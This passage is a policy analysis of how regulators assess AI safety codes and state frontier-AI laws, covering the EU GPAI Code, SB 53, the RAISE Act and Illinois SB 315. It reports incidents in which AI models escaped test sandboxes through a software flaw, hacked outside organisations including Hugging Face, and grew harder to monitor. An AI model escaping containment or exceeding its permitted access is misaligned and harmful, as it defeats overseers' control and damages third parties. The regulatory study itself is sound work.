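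This method can identify companies that have promised less than the code requires. It can't show whether companies keep their promises, or reveal faults in the code itself. For example, the two developers with different tiers for cyberattacks would both score well on Measure 4.2, because each has written down a rule for deciding whether to proceed.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote an example of the framework that a signatory to the code needs. METR (2025) marked which passages came from the code's specific requirements or from the Act, and which came from the general requirement to include a "high-level description" of the company's processes. METR had to explain how it interpreted the general requirement. Drafting an example like this is an easy way to test a code before anyone approves it, because wherever the drafter has to interpret a clause, two developers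 acting in good faith are likely to do different things.

Torchio and Goodger (2025) come closer to assessing the code itself in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a policy paper for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. They trace the text through its three drafts to the final version, which they call an acceptable compromise. But they object that a developer owes the AI Office a full report on a model only when it releases the model, so officials may learn of a dangerous capability too late. The code's text supports their objection, and Measure 7.7 even lets a developer acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim one first.

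Their claim that the code lacks measures to mitigate risks from internal models and models not yet released is too strong. Under Measure 4.2, developers may continue *developing* a model only if they consider its risks acceptable, and Commitment 6 protects models that are still secret. They also report that the final text dropped "adequacy assessments" for developers, but a version survives. After a release, developers must assess at least every 12 months whether their own frameworks are appropriate.

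The critics are mostly right about whistleblowers. Measure 8.3 mentions telling staff about whistleblower protection and not retaliating against them, but only as examples of a healthy risk culture. The critics also want Appendix 1 to include discrimination. It already lists non-discrimination among the subjects a developer should consider, but not among the four risks that every developer must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

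The most official analysis so far covers only Commitment 8, under which developers allocate responsibility for systemic risk. According to its abstract, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, addresses how to interpret the commitment and what developers should do first. It follows the usual methods of legal interpretation, starting with the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, and then the purpose of the rule. It also takes account of general principles of EU law, such as proportionality, and notes practices from other safety-critical industries. It sets out priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

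The report focuses on Measure 8.1 because "the need for clarification is greatest here". The measure requires a company to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and assuring the board that the work is adequate.

Measure 8.1 is quite concrete by this code's standards. A developer is presumed to meet it if it takes certain steps, as appropriate to its risks, such as giving a board committee the oversight role and assigning risk monitoring to at least one senior executive who does not also run research or products. If a measure this specific needed a report more than fifteen months after the code appeared, Measures 4.1 and 5.1 probably need one more urgently.

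A checklist makes a commitment easier to verify, since an inspector can ask for the executive's name and the committee's minutes, but it can't show whether the commitment is sufficient. Lawyers can establish what Measure 8.1 requires by interpreting the text, but finding out whether companies with the right committees release fewer dangerous models would take evidence about the companies' decisions.

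### Does the duty apply before release?

The grade for risks before release is based on the assumption that Article 55 applies at that stage. Whether it does became a practical question in July 2026, when OpenAI models left a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Under the current Article 2(8), the AI Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it is placed on the market or put into service (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before market release, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), concludes from these provisions that the duties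 depend on a model reaching the market. On this reading, a developer could test a very dangerous model for a year without having any duties to the AI Office under Article 55.

The main argument against this reading is that Article 55 covers risks that may stem from the "development" of a model. That word would have little effect if the Act never applied before release. It could still mean that a developer must account for such risks when it releases the model, but by then any harm from the testing has already happened.

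A recital provides a second argument, at least for models that a company uses internally. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model also counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. A model used for purely internal processes is exempt only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others, nobody's rights are affected, and the model does not pose systemic risk. So a developer that uses its most capable model internally may owe the full set of duties before any customer sees it.

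Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. Pistillo sets out the arguments for and against applying the Act to internal use and calls the matter "an open question". Testing is harder to bring within the Act than everyday internal use, because Article 2(8) mentions testing explicitly. But the two can be hard to separate, as when engineers use an unfinished model for their daily work and report its mistakes.

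The result may therefore depend on which model was involved. The exclusion in Article 2(8) applies only *before* a model reaches the market, so it would not cover an internal test of a released model. Stan (2026) reported in *The Next Web* article *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that two OpenAI models, including the company's flagship, Sol, were involved in the July incident. Huxiu describes a model in internal testing that OpenAI did not intend to release. Both accounts could be correct, since there were two models.

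*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concluded that OpenAI had to report this incident under the Act, but that developers may not have to report future ones. OpenAI did disclose it to the AI Office. Regulators would not reliably learn about dangerous tests if the duty to report depended on whether an unreleased model happened to act together with a released one.

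The code is broader than the narrow reading of the Act. Signatories agree to manage risks along the "entire model lifecycle", including the period before release. They must evaluate models at set points during development, sandbox them to reduce the risk that the models copy themselves out of the company, and report serious incidents at any stage. The definition of insider threats includes AI models as well as employees. The experts who drafted the code had clearly considered that a model might cause harm before its release.

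But the evaluations during development can be "lighter-touch", such as automated tests, and need not meet the standards of rigour in Appendix 3. The full assessment is due before release, and a developer can run dangerous tests long before that. The assessment's results may also depend on risky experiments, such as testing a model with few safeguards. The element therefore counts as covered in the table but gets a weak grade for verifiability. The AI Office normally receives the full report only at release, so it would have to request the developer's records to find out what happened during testing.

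The AI Office, which gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, has begun to request information. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, adds that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, and that its requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents.

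Both companies have signed the code, so they have promised to manage risks during development whichever side is right about the law. If the Act does not cover testing, however, breaking that promise would not by itself violate the Act, and the Commission would probably have no basis for a fine. The code would then address a risk that the Act leaves out, but only for signatories that followed it.

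Torchio and Goodger propose that the next version of the code require interim reports before release. This would help if Article 55 already applies before release, because the AI Office would see the evidence while a developer could still change its plans. If Article 2(8) instead excludes testing from the Act, the clause would be entirely voluntary, and legislators would have to amend the Act to make it binding. They could follow California's SB 53, which, Pistillo notes, expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their models.

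## How is a developer's safety framework judged where the law approves no code?

California's SB 53 requires each large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. Unlike the EU, the state has no shared code for a regulator to approve in advance. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and in all three states a developer can break the law by failing to follow its own framework.

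### What a framework must contain

The main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The laws concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

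AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics. They include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the review before release or extensive internal use, outside assessment, the security of unreleased models and the response to incidents. The other two laws list the same topics almost word for word. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly stricter, because it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one.

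| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
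| Duties that a federal rule can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole Act |

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later. From 2027, developers must report critical safety incidents, publish a report on each new model and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also register with the state. In all three states, a developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

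None of the three laws requires an official to judge whether a framework is good enough. The developer just posts the framework on its website. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, but not the frameworks. New York's new AI office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, can write rules to implement the law. The statute's examples of such rules concern reporting and publication, so the office would have a weaker legal basis for a rule that set a minimum level of safety.

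Even the list of topics is easier to satisfy than it seems. A developer could arguably meet the requirement to describe its approach to outside assessment by writing "We do not use outside assessors."

### What counts as a violation

A large developer violates SB 53 if it fails to publish or send a required document in compliant form, report an incident, or follow its own framework. It also violates the law by making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about how it follows its framework. New York and Illinois list the same violations, and Illinois adds failure to have the audit done. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties for these violations.

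The penalties are small for companies of this size, since $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of any large frontier developer's annual revenue. New York's original law allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but legislators cut both figures by 90 percent, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

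These violations mostly concern whether a developer was honest and kept its promises, but an attorney general could use two provisions to challenge a weak framework. All three laws define a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a statement of good intentions probably doesn't qualify, though weak protocols still do.

The ban on misleading statements may be more useful. If a developer with weak safeguards tells the public that those safeguards make a catastrophe very unlikely, the attorney general could challenge the claim even if the developer followed its framework. The law protects a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A cautious developer can avoid such a challenge by claiming very little.

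According to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026), the watchdog group Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with its model GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI denied it. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that the law basically lets a company "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" as long as it is honest about the plan and doesn't violate it. His summary omits the compulsory topics and incident reports, but it fairly describes how the law treats a framework's strength.

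### When following a federal rule is enough

California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's incident reporting rules. The federal requirements must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and their purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal rule then meets the state's reporting duty to the extent that it follows that rule. New York applies the same test but also requires developers to send the state copies of their federal reports. Developers in both states still need a safety framework.

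Here an official does compare one set of rules with another in advance, much as in an adequacy assessment. The comparison is fairly easy for incident reports. A federal rule with a ten-day deadline would be stricter than California's on timing, but if it applied only to incidents that killed at least 20 people, it would leave out some incidents that must be reported in California. The office should then refuse to designate the federal rule.

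In Illinois a federal rule can replace the whole Act, so the test is wider. The rule must also address catastrophic risk "in ways that are substantially equivalent to this Act" and require independent audits at least equivalent to the state's. But the Act sets no level of safety for comparison, so a federal rule could meet the test by requiring companies to write frameworks, follow them and hire auditors. A rule that capped the risk a model may pose but did not require audits would fail the test, even though it might protect people better.

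ASIC, Australia's financial regulator, would also compare remedies before accepting compliance with one rule in place of another. The American statutes don't include remedies in their test, but they partly make up for this by treating a developer that relies on a designated federal rule and then breaks it as having violated state law too. Even a federal guidance document therefore becomes enforceable against a developer that has chosen to rely on it.

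The states can designate only federal rules, so the European Commission's finding that the GPAI Code is adequate has no effect under these provisions. A developer could still publish one framework for both the EU and the states if it covered everything each requires.

### What an Illinois auditor would certify

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a yearly audit "of compliance with the requirements of this Section". That section contains the duties on frameworks, reports about new models, summaries of internal risks and truthful statements. The deadline for reporting incidents is in a different section, so an auditor does not have to check whether the developer met it. Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general, while Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* refers only to the framework requirements,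 which is closer to the text.

The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and recommend ways to improve compliance. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. The auditor does not have to say whether the developer's thresholds are low enough or its safeguards strong enough. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift towards showing that processes are "actually operating as intended", but a process can operate as intended and still leave the public in danger if the company designed it to do too little.

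An auditor will sometimes have to judge substance anyway. If a framework promises "robust" safeguards, the auditor has to decide whether the safeguards were robust to determine whether the developer kept that promise. The Act provides for this by requiring auditors to have worked with experts in the safety of frontier models and by giving them access to unredacted documents. But if a framework promises only "a review by two managers", the auditor only has to check whether two managers reviewed the model. A developer can therefore keep the auditor from judging substance by making precise, undemanding promises.

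The law bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars payment that depends on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again next year. According to the Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, late amendments clarified auditors' qualifications and the content of the audit after several parties, including Anthropic, raised concerns. Anthropic's rivals will have to undergo audits, and Anthropic may have to as well. The state's emergency management agency, which will administer the law, had also raised concerns.

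Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. The developer can remove trade secrets and details whose release would endanger security, so officials may see the auditor's conclusion without all the evidence for it.

### A strict framework and a lax one

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, have equally capable models and frameworks that cover all ten topics. Alder tests whether a model helps novices complete a harmless laboratory task that resembles work on a biological weapon. If the model raises their success rate by more than 10 percentage points, Alder will not release it until outside testers have spent four weeks trying and failing to get around its safeguards. Birch promises to consider extra safeguards if a model can design and produce a dangerous virus without human help.

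In tests, both models raise the success rate by 25 points. Alder delays its release by four weeks, while Birch releases its model the next day. Both developers have followed their frameworks, so an Illinois auditor could truthfully give them the same favourable report.

If Alder instead releases its model after three weeks, it violates the law and risks a penalty of up to $1 million, even though its model has had three weeks of outside testing and Birch's has had none. A careful lawyer would advise Alder to promise less next time. Alder could also avoid the violation by weakening its framework before the release. It would have to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it wouldn't need anyone's permission.

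Publication creates some pressure in the other direction. Anyone can compare the two frameworks, and a journalist or a large customer may ask Birch why its threshold is so high. That works only if they understand what the thresholds mean, and Birch may prefer a few awkward questions to a month's delay.

### Should anyone decide what is sufficient?

The model's supporters argue that governments don't yet know enough to set the rules themselves. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting leaves society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 lets companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own practices, and requires them to disclose evidence that can inform later laws. The report is only partly independent of the industry, because one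 of its writers has since joined Anthropic. Another now works at the California office that receives incident reports.

Flexibility is an advantage because a developer that invents a better test can adopt it the same day, whereas the GPAI Code's signatories may have to wait for an update, which the AI Office coordinates about every two years.

By approving no code, the states also avoid endorsing weak rules. Birch can't tell its critics that a regulator found its framework adequate, and officials have no earlier decision of their own to defend. A weak clause in a shared code can affect every company that relies on it, whereas Birch's high threshold affects only Birch's models. All three laws leave duties under other laws intact, so following a framework is not a general defence.

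The main objection is that nobody has to decide whether Birch's threshold is acceptable. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but the law contains no general duty to take due care. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that California and New York also don't require independent checks of what developers report. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs stronger outside assessment and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

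Many losses of control over a model could fall outside the duty to report, because they count as critical safety incidents only if they cause death or bodily injury or fit another category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control during testing but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

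Courts may end up using older, more general laws to judge whether a framework is sufficient. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws over its models' attack on Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which resembles a claim that a developer failed to follow its framework. But it also alleges that OpenAI developed its models "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". To assess that allegation, a court would have to decide what safeguards were necessary.

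OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state wants a court order to change the company's practices, as well as $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the unfair competition law. An order could protect the public from another incident, but it would come after the attack and bind only OpenAI.

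Four advocacy groups make a broader claim in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), alleging that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX have "no realistic plan to prevent the continued harm" from their technology. The groups can't sue for penalties under SB 53, so they too rely on the unfair competition law. If their case reaches trial, a judge may have to decide whether the five companies' safety plans are good enough, which no official has to do under the three frontier AI laws.

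## What evidence shows whether an approved code works?

The European Commission found the GPAI Code adequate before the duties it covers took effect, so it had no evidence of how models behaved under those duties. A judge hearing California's case against OpenAI, by contrast, can look at what the company's models did. To find out whether the code works, officials need evidence from companies that have used it.

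Evidence of whether an approved code works comes in four kinds. If a town's restaurants adopt a hygiene code that requires cooks to wash their hands before touching food, an official could count the restaurants that display the code's sticker (sign-up), collect owners' figures on soap use (self-reported indicators), send inspectors into the kitchens (independent checks of conduct), or track cases of food poisoning (change in the harm itself).

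A sticker shows only that the owner promised to follow the code. Soap purchases are some evidence that cooks wash their hands, but an owner can buy soap that nobody uses. Inspectors can establish that cooks wash their hands, but not that washing prevents illness. Food poisoning cases are direct evidence of whether the code is sufficient, but they are the hardest to interpret. Cases may fall because of a cool summer. If they don't fall, the official needs the inspectors' findings to know whether the code is too weak or the cooks ignored it.

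### What sign-up can prove

Firms have issued more than 1,300 statements of commitment to the FX Global Code for currency trading. These statements are useful because clients can hold dealers to a public promise. The total also suggests that much of the industry finds the code tolerable.

The 1,300 statements don't show how much of the trading their signatories account for. Andrea Rosen of the Bank of England cited them as proof that the industry wants good practice, then asked for more participation from hedge funds. Lambert describes the hedge funds' door as "currently firmly shut". The delayed currency orders also show that a problem can persist under a code with many supporters.

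Comparing signatories with other firms would provide little evidence of whether a code works. Firms that already behave well have the least to lose by signing, so signatories would probably look better even if the code had changed nothing.

A loss of signatories is more informative. When the largest British banks left the lending standards, outsiders could see that the standards were in trouble. But a company can remain a signatory while promising less and less, as happened under the EU's code on disinformation.

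### The EU's disinformation code

Online platforms, advertisers, fact-checkers and others have had a voluntary EU code against disinformation since 2018 and strengthened it in 2022. The Code of Conduct on Disinformation has 42 signatories, according to its *The Code* page. Its 43 commitments include cutting off advertising income from disinformation, labelling political advertisements and supporting fact-checkers.

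Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU report every six months on what they have done. Their reports combine descriptions with figures, such as how often users decided not to share a post after seeing a warning.

*Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer, 2025) assessed these reports for the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers. It covered eight commitments and seven services from four companies, using the reports for the first half of 2024. Two reviewers examined each service's report, graded how complete and verifiable it was, and compared its claims with outside sources where they could.

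| Company | High | Partial | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Search, YouTube) | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Meta (Facebook, Instagram) | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Microsoft (Bing, LinkedIn) | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| TikTok | 2 | 6 | 0 |

Only 4 of the 32 grades were high. Companies often listed campaigns and tools without saying how many people in each country had used them or whether they had changed anyone's behaviour. Meta, for example, reported on its labels for false posts but gave little evidence of their effect beyond one figure on interrupted shares. Botan and Meyer caution that readers should consider the particular risks of Microsoft's services when interpreting its low grades.

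They also surveyed 91 media literacy experts, fact-checkers and researchers from 25 countries about whether the companies' work was useful. The answers didn't always match the grades. TikTok's report on giving researchers access to data earned a high grade, but the experts rated its support for research "poor". Meta's reports on its work with researchers earned only partial and low grades, but the experts rated that work "excellent". The survey is a rough measure, since the respondents work with the Observatory and some may benefit from the programmes they rated. Still, an official who had read only the reports would have ranked the two companies in the opposite order from the experts their work was meant to help.

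In October 2024 the signatories asked for the code to come under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, where national regulators sit, each endorsed this on 13 February 2025. *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice* (Hermanns, 2025) reports that both found the code met the Act's conditions. Since 1 July 2025, full adherence "may be considered as an appropriate risk mitigation measure" for the largest platforms, according to the European Commission.

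On 22 January 2025, three weeks before the opinions, the Commission published the companies' commitments for the new version of the code. Several of the platforms had scaled theirs down considerably, according to Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments under European Code of Practice*. A code's text can meet every legal condition even if the companies it was written for accept only parts of it.

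In *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, EFCSN, a European network of fact-checkers, accuses some platforms of officially abandoning commitments while still presenting themselves as signatories. Fact-checkers have an interest here, since platforms pay some of them, but the network considers the code itself still fit for purpose and blames the companies. The word "full" in the Commission's phrase should help, because a platform that has dropped its fact-checking commitments can't claim full adherence. Officials should therefore count both the signatories and the commitments each one has accepted.

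Because of the code's new status, an independent auditor must also now check each year whether the largest platforms keep their commitments. According to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026), the platforms published their first reports under the new arrangement in March 2026, covering the second half of 2025. An auditor with access to internal records can verify claims that Botan and Meyer could not, such as whether a platform applied its labels in every country.

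An audit doesn't measure whether people see or believe less disinformation. The code provides for "structural indicators" to help assess its impact, but in their 2025 opinions the Commission and the Board were still calling on the signatories to implement them. The EU therefore gave the code legal weight before it had a working measure of disinformation's harm.

A war or an election can increase the amount of false material online even if every platform keeps its promises, so a change in that amount does not by itself show whether a code works. A platform can instead show a fact-check to a random half of users and compare what the two halves do next. According to Botan and Meyer, Google tests its fact-checking panels this way. Such a test can show that a panel reduces sharing, but not that it changed an election.

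### Did AI companies keep their promises to the White House?

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. They promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find weaknesses, to share information about risks, and to protect the weights, or parameters, of unreleased models.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point only if its own published documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored every case and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

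The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple scored lowest with 13. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent and eleven scores of zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, but with eleven zeros and no perfect score it can't exceed 21.)

The companies scored highest, at 92 percent, on marking AI-generated audio and images. But half of them didn't make models that produce either, and many of those companies got their points automatically. An average of a code's indicators should leave out any that don't apply to the company.

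A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good security that it prefers not to describe. The companies had not promised to publish proof, except in the commitment on public reporting. Wang and colleagues reply that, for each security indicator, at least one company had disclosed enough to meet it, so the others could probably have disclosed something without helping thieves.

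A company can also get a point too easily. Every company got one for taking part in an information-sharing forum, because all of them belonged to the same US government consortium. Meta got the child-protection point for its partnership with Thorn, a child-safety organisation, although the researchers noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 percent. The first group may have worked harder to keep its word, or the White House may have started with companies that were already doing these things. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would need to know what each company did before it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what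 they have done for each commitment, for instance six months after making it, and specify what they changed because of it.

An earlier check relied on the companies' own answers. MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done in the first year, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found more progress on technical measures such as watermarking than on information sharing and public reporting.

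There seems to be no comparable public study of whether companies comply with the GPAI Code. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), for example, analyses how well the text of the safety chapter suits AI agents, not whether companies follow it. Researchers who tried to score the signatories would have the same problem as Wang and colleagues, because developers send their full model reports to the AI Office and not to the public. The AI Office can also demand more information.

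### What the AI Office has asked so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information", and that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes the Commission's approach before August as very cooperative.

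The European Commission asked AI developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, described these questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. According to Constantin, she added a question in October about whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

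These choices are sensible because they concern parts of the GPAI Code that outsiders can only partly verify. The answers are still self-reports, but they respond to an official's questions, unlike the platforms' reports on disinformation. A company that ignores a request receives another and then risks a fine.

Press reports differ on which companies got which questions. Euractiv reported that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Dunya News, says that the requests to more than 30 companies were about safety and security, and that questions about transparency and copyright followed. In Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients.

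She also told Euractiv that not every developer received the safety questions, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some. Leaving those companies out is a reasonable way to save time, but the AI Office will need comparable answers from them if it wants to know how the code works in general.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents, according to a Rapporteur report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

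Under the GDPR, an accredited monitoring body would check whether such answers were true, but for the GPAI Code the AI Office has to do this itself. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, a regulation in force since 10 August 2026 governs how the Commission evaluates models and gets access to them. The AI Office has also opened whistleblower and complaints tools, so it can compare a company's answer with reports from employees and business customers.

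If the Commission finds a serious problem, it can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying in September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

### How the answers could change the finding of adequacy

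Suppose a developer tells the AI Office that its model escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's server. If the developer had not used the sandbox that the code requires, the Commission has a reason to enforce the code, and the clause itself may be fine. If the developer had followed the clause and the model still escaped, the clause was insufficient for that model. If the developer and the AI Office can't agree on whether the sandbox met the requirement, the clause is not verifiable enough.

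The November question about changed practices may prove the most useful. If both companies responded by adding the same safeguard, and it would have stopped the escapes but the code doesn't require it, the Commission has found something missing from the code. Companies may also add safeguards mainly to impress a regulator, so officials should compare each one with what went wrong.

Incident counts are harder to use because a low count may reflect poor detection. If one developer reports twelve escapes in 10,000 tests, all of which it found within an hour, and another reports two, both of which it heard about from the victims, the second probably has worse control over its models despite reporting fewer escapes. Officials should therefore ask how many tests a company ran and who discovered each incident.

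A year without incidents would be weak evidence that a code works, particularly for the worst risks. The code's safeguards against a biological attack could be weak even if nobody has used a model to carry one out. Near misses are better evidence because they show that a safeguard worked at least once, as when a measure required by the code stops a model from leaving its sandbox. For harms too rare to count, officials can ask skilled testers to try to get around the safeguards and record how often they succeed.

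If models become harder to monitor, safeguards that depend on people noticing what a model is doing get weaker. The wording that the Commission found adequate in 2025 could then offer less protection in 2027, even if every signatory follows the code.

Companies have reasons not to be frank about this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that media backlash over incident reports could lead developers to obscure safety information and assessors to soften their conclusions. The prospect of a fine probably makes companies even less frank, since the AI Office would use their answers to judge both them and the code. The office could encourage frankness by treating incidents that companies find and report promptly more leniently than those they conceal.

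### When to revise the code early

The Commission and the AI Board must regularly monitor whether the GPAI Code achieves its objectives, and the first of the Code's two-yearly updates is expected by about mid-2027. Unlike the FCA's recognition of a code, the Commission's finding that the GPAI Code is adequate doesn't expire, so somebody has to decide to review it.

The clearest reason to review an approved code early is a serious incident at a company that followed the relevant clause. One such incident should be enough to start a review.

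Regulators also have good reason to doubt that a code works when an exception becomes normal practice. Signatories to the EU's general-purpose AI code, for example, can go without outside evaluators if they can't find anyone qualified. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that the supply of qualified assessors may be a constraint. If most signatories told the AI Office that they had found nobody, the code would still require outside evaluation, but hardly any would take place.

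The involvement of AI agents in the summer's incidents does not by itself show that the code is out of date. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that the code already covers risks such as models that keep learning and models that collude with other AI systems. To conclude that the code is out of date, the Commission would first need evidence that companies applied those provisions to their agents and that the provisions were too weak.

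Early revision also risks losing signatories, who can refuse to sign a stronger text if they dislike it. Several platforms used the disinformation code's move into the Digital Services Act to drop commitments, and AI developers could do the same. Where a clause is merely unclear, the Commission can avoid this risk by publishing its interpretation, as the FCA did for delayed currency orders. It can't add a missing safeguard this way, because that would require a new commitment.

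## What expertise and access does a regulator need to judge an AI code?

Officials who monitor whether the GPAI Code works have to tell whether a failure occurred because a clause was too weak or because a company ignored it. The expertise and access they need for this depend on whether they are judging the Code's coverage, sufficiency or verifiability.

Suppose a code contains the clause "Developers shall test a model's hacking abilities only in a sealed environment and shall keep the logs for two years." A lawyer with no special knowledge of AI can compare the clause with Article 55 and conclude that it addresses risks from a model's development.

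The regulator needs a security engineer to judge whether the environment would contain a capable model. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 after reaching the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in third-party software, according to Stan. An engineer who expects such flaws would want a second barrier or an alarm, but the clause requires neither. The regulator also needs people who can measure how good new models are at finding flaws, and people who can estimate how likely an escape is and how much harm it would do. Otherwise it can't tell whether a second barrier is worth the cost.

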